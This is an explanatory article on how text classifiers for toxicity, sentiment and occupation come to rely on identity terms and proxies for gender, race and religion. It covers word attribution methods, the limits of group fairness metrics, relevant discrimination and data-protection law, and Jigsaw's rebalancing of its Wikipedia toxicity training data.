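# Reducing text classifiers' reliance on gender, race and other protected attributes

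## Text classifiers, protected attributes and word attribution

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Websites use classifiers to filter abusive comments, companies to gauge opinion about their products, and recruiters to sort candidates. Developers usually train them on texts that people have labelled, and the classifiers learn any regularity that helps predict the labels. Some of these regularities involve protected attributes, such as race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. Discrimination law forbids unjustified differences in treatment based on these attributes. In a well-known case, Amazon's recruitment tool learned to downgrade résumés containing the word "women", as Greco, Zhou and colleagues recount in *NLPGuard* (2024).

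A classifier relies on a protected attribute to the degree that its output depends on that attribute. It can do so through identity terms, which are words that name or signal the attribute ("Muslim", "gay", "she"), or through proxies, which are features that merely correlate with it, such as a women's college mentioned in a biography. Reliance differs from unequal accuracy, which group fairness metrics measure by comparing error rates or selection rates across groups. Requiring a classifier not to rely on protected attributes is closer to "fairness through unawareness", the view that a procedure is fair if it does not explicitly use them.

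### Three tasks

Most of the research concerns three tasks. One is toxicity classification, in which the program flags insulting or abusive comments. Hate speech detection is closely related. Greco and colleagues examined a classifier that gave a toxicity score of 0.88 out of 1 to a sentence whose correct label is non-toxic, "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged."

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the feeling they express. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) give the example "Yup, I goin to be a great guest!", which is labelled positive.

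In occupation classification, a program predicts a person's job from their biography. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical nurse, Nancy Lee. The researchers remove the opening sentence of her biography, which states her job. The program must then predict the label "nurse" from the remaining text, which says "She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998" and describes her experience in surgery and patient support.

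### From text to score to label

Many of the classifiers in this literature start from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a language model that splits a text into words and word fragments and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. In the smaller version, each vector has 768 numbers, and twelve layers of computation revise each vector using the others. In pre-training, the developers hid 15% of the words and fragments in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles and trained the model to fill them in. This teaches the model general patterns in the language, but not how to do a particular task such as classification.

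Fine-tuning adapts the pre-trained model to a specific task. BERT places a special marker before every text, and the marker's final vector summarizes the text. The developer adds a single output layer that turns this vector into a score for each label, then trains all the parameters, including the pre-trained ones, on labelled examples. Training rewards correct labels but gives no information about which words are legitimate grounds for them. If "gay" occurs mostly in toxic training comments, raising the toxicity score of comments that contain the word reduces the training error.

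The classifier flags a sentence when its score is above a threshold. Of the harmless sentences that Greco and colleagues show, one about black people scored 0.53 and one about a marriage bill scored 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 flags both. Raising the threshold to 0.7 avoids flagging them, but the sentence about the modern city is still flagged.

Since texts that deserve a flag are usually rare, plain accuracy is a poor guide to quality. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and that a classifier flags 120 comments, 80 of them correctly. It is right about 94% of all comments, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 90%. More informative measures are:

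- **Precision**, the share of flagged comments that are toxic: 80 of 120, or 0.67.
- **Recall**, also called the true positive rate, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. Its counterpart is the false positive rate, the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged: 40 of 900, or 4.4%.
- **F1**, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73. Macro F1 averages the F1 of each class equally (0.85 here), while weighted F1 counts each class by its size (0.94).
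- **AUC**, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The toxicity classifier in *NLPGuard* had a macro F1 of 0.82 and a weighted F1 of 0.93 on the toxicity label, and a mean AUC of 0.986 over six related labels. A classifier can score this well and still rely heavily on identity terms. If 1% of harmless comments mention gay people and the classifier scores all of them as more toxic than every toxic comment, the AUC falls by only about 0.01.

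Large language models now do some of this work without fine-tuning. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) prompted large language models with a definition of hate speech, a text and a question about it, and compared these models with fine-tuned BERT models. Small classifiers remain in use largely because they are faster and cheaper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for a specialised model and half a second to five seconds for a large language model, which can cost up to 400 times as much, though the gap varies with model size and hardware.

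### Attributes a text mentions and attributes it reveals

The sentence about the modern city mentions gay people but does not reveal whether its author is gay. The biography of Nancy Lee reveals the sex of the person the classifier is assessing. Both texts contain an identity term, and the two situations are easy to treat as one. Wang and colleagues, for example, define sensitive tokens as words that denote the group of the "speaker or target".

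Other researchers separate the roles. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, distinguish harm to a text's subject, reader and author. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) similarly distinguishes the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking.

The roles matter because "the classifier should not use the attribute" means something different in each situation. For a biography, the requirement is fairly simple. De-Arteaga and colleagues hold that if two biographies differ only in the sex of their subject, the predicted job should be the same, so replacing "she" with "he" should not change the prediction. This holds even where the pronoun is informative. Most nurses are women, so a classifier that counts "she" as evidence for "nurse" may well gain accuracy, but the rule forbids that gain because it comes from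 judging a person by their group.

An equivalent ban would go too far for a comment that mentions a group. "Gay people disgust me" is an attack on a group, and "Spiders disgust me" is not, but a classifier that ignored the word "gay" could not tell them apart. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) recommends testing for such asymmetrical cases, in which a sentence is toxic with one identity term and harmless with another. It is reasonable to demand only that the word by itself not count as evidence of toxicity, though it may change what the rest of the sentence means. Greco and colleagues allow for this by asking that classifiers not use words tied to protected characteristics "unless necessary". The people harmed by a mistake also differ. A filter that reacts to the word "gay" alone blocks comments from anyone who discusses the subject, whatever their orientation, although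 gay people probably write about it more.

A text can also reveal its author's group without any identity term. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a neural network rated an African American author's message negative because of "Yup" and "goin", but rated the same message positive when it came from a white author and used "Yes" and "going". To see how such an association arises, they trained a classifier on tweets in which 80% of the white authors' examples were positive and 80% of the Black authors' were negative. It wrongly rated 47% of white authors' negative tweets as positive, compared with 23% of Black authors'. Because they built this imbalance on purpose, the experiment shows that a classifier can pick up group membership from style, but not how often this happens in ordinary data.

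Word lists therefore address only part of the problem. Rauh and colleagues point to coded phrases such as "international bankers", which can allude to Jews without naming them, and to words like "redskin", which can be an insult or a type of potato depending on the context.

### Attributes a model encodes and attributes it uses

Classifiers can still infer a protected attribute from text after the identity terms are deleted. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles from biographies and trained new classifiers to predict each subject's gender from the remaining text. On a sample balanced by gender and occupation, where chance accuracy is 50%, these classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time.

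Researchers run the same kind of test inside a model by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the model's internal vectors. If the probe predicts better than chance, the model encodes the attribute. Testing whether the model's output depends on the attribute requires an intervention, in which researchers change or remove the attribute, hold the rest as constant as possible, and check whether the output changes.

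Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used grammatical properties to show that a probe can find information in a model's vectors that the model barely uses. A probe could tell from BERT's vectors whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they erased this information from the vectors, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%, so some of that drop came from removing directions at all, but the remaining drop is large. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the effect of erasure.

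The same gap appears with demographic identity. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) prompted the language model Mistral-7B to answer survey questions as a member of a given group. The model's internal arrangement of groups partly matched the differences between real groups' answers. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt shifted the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error against the real survey.

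Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) note in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that a model may encode only features relevant to its task and still reveal group membership, because those features correlate with the group. For example, midwifery experience is a fair reason to predict "nurse", but it is also evidence of the person's sex. A successful probe is therefore a reason to check whether the model relies on the attribute, but it does not measure that reliance. A failed probe is more informative because a model can hardly use information that its vectors do not contain, although a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.

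### Word attribution

Word attribution methods examine a classifier's reliance on protected attributes through the words in its input. They score each word in a text by its contribution to the classifier's prediction for that text. The score is positive if the word pushed the prediction towards the label in question and negative if it pushed the prediction away.

The simplest method, occlusion, is to delete one word, run the classifier again and record the change in its output. In an invented example, a classifier might give the sentence "My gay neighbours are lovely" a toxicity score of 0.70.

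| Deleted word | Score without it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| My | 0.69 | +0.01 |
| gay | 0.20 | +0.50 |
| neighbours | 0.67 | +0.03 |
| are | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| lovely | 0.85 | −0.15 |

The word "gay" accounts for most of the score, and without it the score would fall well below a threshold of 0.5. "Lovely" lowers the score. However, occlusion can miss a word's influence when another word in the sentence has the same effect. Suppose a sentence contains both "gay" and "lesbian", and either word alone is enough to raise the score from 0.10 to 0.80. Deleting one leaves the score at 0.80 because the other is still there, so both words receive an attribution of zero.

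Shapley values, a tool from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, deal with this case. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. In the example, whichever of the two words comes first adds 0.70 and the later one adds nothing, so each gets 0.35. The values always add up to the full score minus the score with no words present. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because a sentence of 20 words has about a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. One of these methods, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the classifier's scores on a sample of subsets.

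Integrated Gradients works with the numbers that represent the words. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of the input's *i*-th number as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the classifier's score, x is the text as a list of numbers, and x′ is a baseline that represents the absence of content, usually all zeros for text. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. At each point, the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score changes with xᵢ. The integral averages these gradients, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the difference between xᵢ and its baseline value. Each word is represented by many such numbers, so the analyst combines the results into one score per word, for instance by adding them up.

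The path is necessary because the gradient at the end point can mislead. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stay flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the entire score. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps along the path.

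Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree without either being wrong. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of zero and actual values of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one method over the other somewhat subjective. Researchers later found counterexamples to their argument that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) instead gives other sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. Experiments are still needed to test whether attributions can be trusted to expose bias, because these proofs don't address that.

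### From single sentences to the whole model

All these scores are local, meaning that each explains one prediction. To describe the classifier as a whole, Greco and colleagues average a word's scores over all its occurrences. If "gay" appears in four flagged comments with scores of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.00, its global score is 0.30. Sorting the vocabulary by this average ranks words by how strongly they push the classifier towards the label.

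They produced such rankings for their toxicity classifier with both Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The two rankings shared 307 of their top 400 words. Integrated Gradients took about 0.2 seconds per text and SHAP about 30 seconds.

Dividing by frequency lets rare but influential words reach the top, but it also means that a word seen only once is ranked on a single score. Averaging also hides variation, because a word that raises the score in half of its sentences and lowers it equally in the other half averages zero. Greco and colleagues computed the toxicity ranking only from texts that the classifier had flagged, so a high position means that the word contributed strongly in those texts. The ranking does not show what share of all comments containing the word the classifier would flag.

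## Why equal error rates do not show whether a classifier uses identity

Developers usually check a classifier for bias with group fairness metrics, which measure its results on a particular set of labelled texts. Two classifiers can have identical results on that set even if only one of them reacts to identity terms.

### The main group fairness metrics

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the classifier flags or selects a text, Y = 1 that this is the correct decision, and A the group. In a toxicity test, A is usually the group that the comment mentions. In a hiring test, it is the candidate's own group. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate for groups *a* and *b*:

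P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different criterion, equalised odds, which compares only texts with the same correct label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1, the two sides are the groups' true positive rates (TPR). With y = 0, they are the false positive rates (FPR). Researchers report departures from equality as gaps:

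TPR gap = TPRₐ − TPR_b  and  FPR gap = FPRₐ − FPR_b

A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal rates only among people who deserve the favourable outcome. In hiring, that means a TPR gap of zero. In toxicity classification, the favourable outcome is for a comment to stay up, so the closest equivalent is an FPR gap of zero.

These criteria can conflict. If a share *p* of the comments mentioning a group is toxic, the classifier flags p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR of them. Suppose 20% of the comments mentioning one group and 10% of those mentioning another are toxic, and the classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 for both. It satisfies equalised odds but flags 20% of the comments about the first group and 12.5% of those about the second. When error rates are equal, selection rates differ by the difference in *p* times (TPR − FPR). This gap disappears only if the groups have the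 same share of toxic comments or the classifier flags toxic and harmless comments at the same rate, which would make it useless.

### A perfect test result with a biased score

A hypothetical toxicity classifier scores harmless comments 0.1 and toxic comments 0.6. Mentioning group A adds 0.3 to the score, and mentioning group B adds nothing. The classifier flags comments that score 0.5 or more.

| Comment | Mentions B | Mentions A |
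|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the test set | 0.1, allowed | 0.4, allowed |
| Toxic, in the test set | 0.6, flagged | 0.9, flagged |
| Harmless but borderline, not in the test set | 0.3, allowed | 0.6, flagged |

The classifier labels every comment in the test set correctly. Both groups have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, and the overall AUC is 1. If both groups have the same share of toxic comments, demographic parity holds too. Yet the word for group A raises the score of every comment in which it appears. A sarcastic but harmless comment that would otherwise score 0.3 is flagged as toxic if it mentions A but not if it mentions B.

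A researcher can detect this bias with an identity swap, which replaces one identity term with another and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but only by comparing scores. Each swap in the test set changes the score by 0.3 without moving it across the threshold, so comparing decisions alone shows no difference.

Better group metrics would also help here. Hardt and colleagues' criterion can apply to the score itself, requiring equally toxic comments to have the same score distribution in both groups. This classifier fails that requirement, since at a threshold of 0.35 it would flag all harmless comments about A and none about B. A larger test set would help as well. If 50 of every 1,000 harmless comments about each group were borderline, the FPR would be 5% for A and 0% for B. The metric therefore depends on which comments are in the test set, even though the extra 0.3 is always present.

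### Groups that appear in different contexts

Checking scores instead of decisions does not solve the problem when different groups come up in different kinds of text. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that a classifier can then satisfy equalised odds but completely fail tests that swap identity terms, or the reverse.

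Suppose all test comments mentioning Muslims are about planning permission for mosques, and all those mentioning Buddhists are about meditation. A classifier could score every test comment correctly but give a high toxicity score to any comment that combines "Muslim" with meditation. The test data contains no such comment, so the classifier has no errors and no gap between groups at any threshold. Replacing "Buddhist" with "Muslim" in a harmless comment about meditation would show that its score depends on the identity word.

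A second classifier does not use religious terms at all, so swapping one for another never changes its score. It flags none of the harmless comments about meditation but half of those about planning disputes, because words such as "protest" and "objection" raise its score. Its FPR is 50% for comments mentioning Muslims and 0% for comments mentioning Buddhists.

Real topics overlap more than the ones in this example, but it shows why neither measurement can replace the other. Group metrics average over texts that people actually write, in which identity terms appear with particular subjects. Identity swaps break that connection and create some sentences that nobody would write. A developer who reduces the bias found by one measurement may leave the bias found by the other unchanged, or make it worse.

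### Using a proxy instead of an identity term

A classifier can also pass every identity swap and still treat people differently through a proxy. For example, a program might screen résumés from 200 women and 200 men, with half of each group qualified. Qualified candidates score 0.7, unqualified ones score 0.2, and the program shortlists anyone with at least 0.5. It ignores names and pronouns but deducts 0.3 when a résumé mentions a women's college, as 40 of the qualified women's résumés do.

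Those 40 women's scores drop to 0.4, so they miss the shortlist. The TPR is 60% for women and 100% for men. This difference shows a problem that a test of identity terms would miss, because changing "she" to "he" has no effect on any score and a word attribution method would correctly give both pronouns zero.

But the TPR gap closes if 40 of the qualified men mention belonging to a fraternity (an American student society for men) and the program also deducts 0.3 for that. Both groups then have a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0%, which satisfies equalised odds. Demographic parity also holds. Yet the program relies on proxies for sex no less than before, and it now rejects 80 qualified people because of them instead of 40.

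### Two scores with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues proved a more general limit on what they call "oblivious" criteria, which use only the correct outcomes, the groups and the predictions or scores, without considering what the input features mean. Their own criterion is oblivious, as are all the metrics above. They constructed two situations that most people would judge differently but that give identical results on every oblivious test.

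In one situation, a lender has two features. One reveals the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home. The other, such as financial activity, is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the two, so an applicant's group raises or lowers their score. In the other situation, the lender has only the applicant's wealth. Wealth differs between the groups, but repayment depends on wealth alone, so the most accurate score is wealth itself.

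The construction uses two equally large groups, A = +1 and A = −1, and two outcomes, Y = +1 (repaid) and Y = −1 (defaulted). In the situation with group information, the odds of repayment are e² to 1 in group +1 (a probability of about 88%) and 1 to e² in group −1 (about 12%). Financial activity equals Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, and the best score is R = A + financial activity. Within group +1, R is therefore centred on 2 for those who repay and on 0 for those who default. At a given score *r*, the odds of repayment are e²ʳ to 1 in both groups.

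Hardt and colleagues build the other situation by giving wealth exactly this distribution in each group and setting the odds of repayment at e²ʳ for wealth *r*. The joint distribution of group, outcome and score is then the same in both situations. The score based on wealth therefore fails any metric that the score based on group membership fails, including equalised odds.

Inspecting the features does not show whether a classifier uses identity either, unless someone decides what the features mean, because a feature such as wealth could equal the sum of two other features in the dataset. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, revisits this limit and argues that the useful debate is about which assumptions to make about the causes behind the data. Identity swaps rest on a modest assumption of this kind. The researcher must decide that a word names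 a group and that changing it should not change the label. Garg and colleagues note that this is easier to define than what would have happened if a person had been of another race.

Adding more group metrics would not remove the limit. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) considers criteria that compare the average of some function of the features between two groups. It proves that if the groups' data differ at all, then for any finite list of satisfied criteria there is another that is violated. For example, two groups can have the same mean and variance but differently shaped distributions. Each well-chosen addition to the list reduces the largest difference that can remain, but never to zero. The theorem is a reason to distrust a list of satisfied criteria, but it does not provide a way to detect reliance on identity, because groups can differ even if the classifier ignores identity.

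### The case for ignoring identity

"Fairness through unawareness" directly addresses how decisions are made. The résumé example shows its appeal. If the program had deducted points for the word "she", a woman it rejected would have a grievance, even if the employer could show that it had wrongly rejected just as many men. Those errors would not make her sex a good reason to reject her.

The requirement also has practical advantages. It covers every text the classifier might receive, including those missing from the test set, and it can be applied without a record of anyone's group. A developer also cannot satisfy it by adding mistakes about the other group, which is what the deduction for fraternities did.

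Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016) broadened this idea in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*. They define a classifier's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its input features fair to use, so a single widely rejected feature limits the classifier's score. To measure it, they asked 100 American workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk about nine features for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The features came from ProPublica's data on COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have used.

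| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it improves accuracy | Fair if it makes Black people more likely to be rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible combinations of features. The most accurate, at 68.1%, used age, race, sex and three counts of earlier offences. They rated its outcome fairness as high, based on the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. But only 12% of respondents thought all its features were fair. So a classifier trained on real data had fairly similar error rates for both groups while using race as an explicit input.

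A classifier that used only the number of prior offences had a process fairness of 0.95 and small differences in error rates, but its accuracy fell to 63.0%, compared with 55.6% when using no features. The survey's respondents were unrepresentative, because only 16 of the 100 were non-white and three were Black. The survey is therefore better evidence that people object to particular inputs than of how many people do.

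A more basic weakness is that this measure does not account for how the classifier uses its inputs. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) raises this objection and adds that the ratings are subjective. A classifier that receives race as an input but gives it a weight of zero could still score no higher than 0.21. Text also has no column labelled "race" for a survey to ask about. The input is words, any of which may or may not affect the result.

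Later definitions therefore use attribution scores. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) measures whether similar individuals from two groups receive similar explanations for their predictions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) tests whether a second classifier can predict people's group from the attribution scores of their features. Such tests assess the decision process but do not separate legitimate from illegitimate reasons. In the lending example, a score based only on wealth would fail Mougan Navarro's test because wealth differs between the groups.

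### The objection from proxies

The standard objection to unawareness is that removing an attribute from the input does not remove the information. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call the remaining information a redundant encoding. They cite a study that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own answer would not have hidden it. In redlining, lenders refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color, and do not need to ask applicants about race.

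A classifier can use a proxy that its developers don't know about. Text has many such proxies, as the earlier tests on biographies without gendered words suggest. Hardt and colleagues conclude that ignoring protected attributes ("unawareness") is ineffective. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) points to documented discrimination under race-blind policies in education, housing and credit, but also cites studies in which blind procedures worked for specific tasks.

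The harm proxies do depends on the training labels. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on five tabular and two medical image datasets. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, varied how well the other features predicted group membership, and kept the test labels unchanged. Combining biased labels with strong proxies could do far more harm than having few examples from the disadvantaged group. This makes sense because a classifier can only learn to reproduce a prejudice against a group if something in the input identifies the group.

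Reliance on proxies is harder to measure than reliance on identity words, which can be tested by swapping the words. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, change a rejected applicant's profile slightly until the classifier accepts it, then use a separate classifier to predict the applicant's sex from the new profile. In their example, a woman called Anna needs a longer employment contract and a higher income to get a loan, and the second classifier predicts that the applicant with the changed profile is male. They treat this change in predicted sex as a sign of bias. But income and job security are reasonable grounds for granting a loan, and they may differ between women and men, so the change does not by itself show that the loan classifier is using them as substitutes for sex.

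Removing all information about the group is not a general solution. Smola and Smola prove that when groups have different rates of positive outcomes, features that carry no information about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, have no predictive value. Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for the same reason. They also show that removing only some of the group information can preserve some predictive value, but that features lose more of it the more the groups' rates differ.

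The objection shows that ignoring identity terms is not enough to prevent discrimination, not that relying on them is harmless. Someone still has to judge which correlated features are legitimate. Dwork and colleagues express that judgment as a distance *d* between individuals. If M(x) is the probability of each outcome for person *x*, and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, a fair classifier must satisfy D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y). An identity swap can be seen as a special case in which two texts that differ only in an identity term have a distance of zero. For most other pairs, people must first agree on the distance, which Dwork and colleagues acknowledge is one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

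### What group metrics do well

Someone who loses a job or has a harmless comment removed because of a classifier's error suffers the same loss whether the error came from a pronoun, a proxy or a lack of training examples. A classifier that ignores identity terms but misclassifies text in one group's dialect may well do more damage than one that gives "she" a small weight and rarely changes a decision because of it. The disparity ProPublica found in COMPAS, as Smola and Smola recount, matters even if race was never an input: among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

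Group metrics also work when outsiders cannot inspect a system. Hardt and colleagues note that, for two groups and a yes-or-no decision, eight numbers determine every oblivious criterion (one that depends only on the decision, the true outcome and group membership), and a moderately large sample is enough to estimate them. They also argue that under equalised odds, a company cannot profit from high accuracy on the majority alone, because the group it predicts worst limits its performance on everyone, which gives it a reason to collect better data about that group.

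Such an audit requires knowing which group each text belongs to. For toxicity filters, the auditor can use a list of identity terms to sort comments by the group they mention. For authors and job candidates, the auditor must know or estimate each person's race, sex or religion, which an organisation that is strictly blind to these attributes refuses to collect. Kilbertus describes cryptographic protocols for training and auditing on encrypted sensitive data, so that users need not reveal it to the company.

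Error rates also measure only how well predictions match the labels, which may themselves be wrong. A classifier that exactly reproduces its labels always satisfies equalised odds. If annotators wrongly mark harmless comments about gay people as toxic in both the training and test data, a classifier that learns to copy those labels makes no measurable errors. Replacing "gay" with another identity term would still reveal the classifier's reliance on the word.

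### Does the law forbid learning from protected attributes?

Greco and colleagues justify removing identity terms partly by saying that future laws will require that "learning shall not be done on protected attributes". Cornacchia and colleagues go further and write that current AI regulations "require discarding sensitive features". Neither statement is accurate as a general description of the law in late 2026. Discrimination law mainly regulates how organisations treat people and the effects of their practices. It has no general ban on using identity terms or protected attributes in training data.

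British law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Section 13 of the Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic". Section 19 defines indirect discrimination as applying the same criterion to everyone when it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The EU's equality directives, including the Race Equality Directive of 2000, make the same distinction. With limited exceptions, organisations cannot justify direct discrimination.

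A recruitment program that deducts points for "she" resembles direct discrimination, while deducting points for career breaks looks more like indirect discrimination, which the employer may try to justify. Using a very close proxy can also be direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held that offering free swimming to people of state pension age was direct sex discrimination, because that age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The legal position of a toxicity filter is less clear, because it reacts to the subject of a comment and not necessarily to its author's characteristics.

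Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a US employment law, distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentionally different treatment, from disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to one group. An employer whose practice has a disparate impact must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but it did not repeal the statute.

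Title VII also prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in employment-related tests. This could be a problem for Hardt and colleagues' method of achieving equalised odds, which sets a separate threshold for each group after training.

New York City's Local Law 144, which Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) mention in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and the employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. In the résumé example, the program that penalises only women's colleges selects 30% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.60. When it also penalises fraternities, the ratio rises to 1.00. The audit doesn't measure applicants' qualifications or the reasons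 for decisions, so it is closer to demographic parity than to a test of whether the program relies on identity.

European data protection law comes closest to the ban that Greco and colleagues expect. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data about ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and some other matters unless an exception applies. It does not list sex, and it covers personal data rather than a classifier's use of identity terms as such.

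The EU recently widened the exceptions through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that added Article 4a on sensitive data. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that providers of high-risk systems may process such data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, limit re-use, secure the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a extends this permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026, before legislators adopted the change, the EU's data protection bodies asked them to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited.

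The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues observe that the Act does not specify how to do this in practice. For most high-risk systems, the Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Once the duties apply, a provider may need to process protected attributes to comply.

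## Swapping identity words in a Wikipedia toxicity classifier

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, trained an early toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data and tried to correct it by adding text to that data. Garg and colleagues then measured the effect of identity terms more directly by swapping them, and compared three ways of training a classifier to be unaffected by the swaps.

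### An imbalance in the training data

The training set held 127,820 comments. Raters marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and counted how often each appeared. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. The last column below applies this calculation to other terms.

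| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of its comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The network could in principle have learned which contexts make a word like "gay" an insult, but the training data contained too few harmless uses for that distinction to reduce its error on that data much.

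To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the most affected terms until the toxic share for each term matched the share in the whole dataset. Harmless comments with these words were scarce, so they used passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic. A check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were not. They also balanced each range of text lengths separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and a network trained on harmless uses of "gay" only in long passages could still have associated the word with toxicity in short comments. In total they added 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original data. By the arithmetic above, balancing "gay" alone required roughly 3,000.

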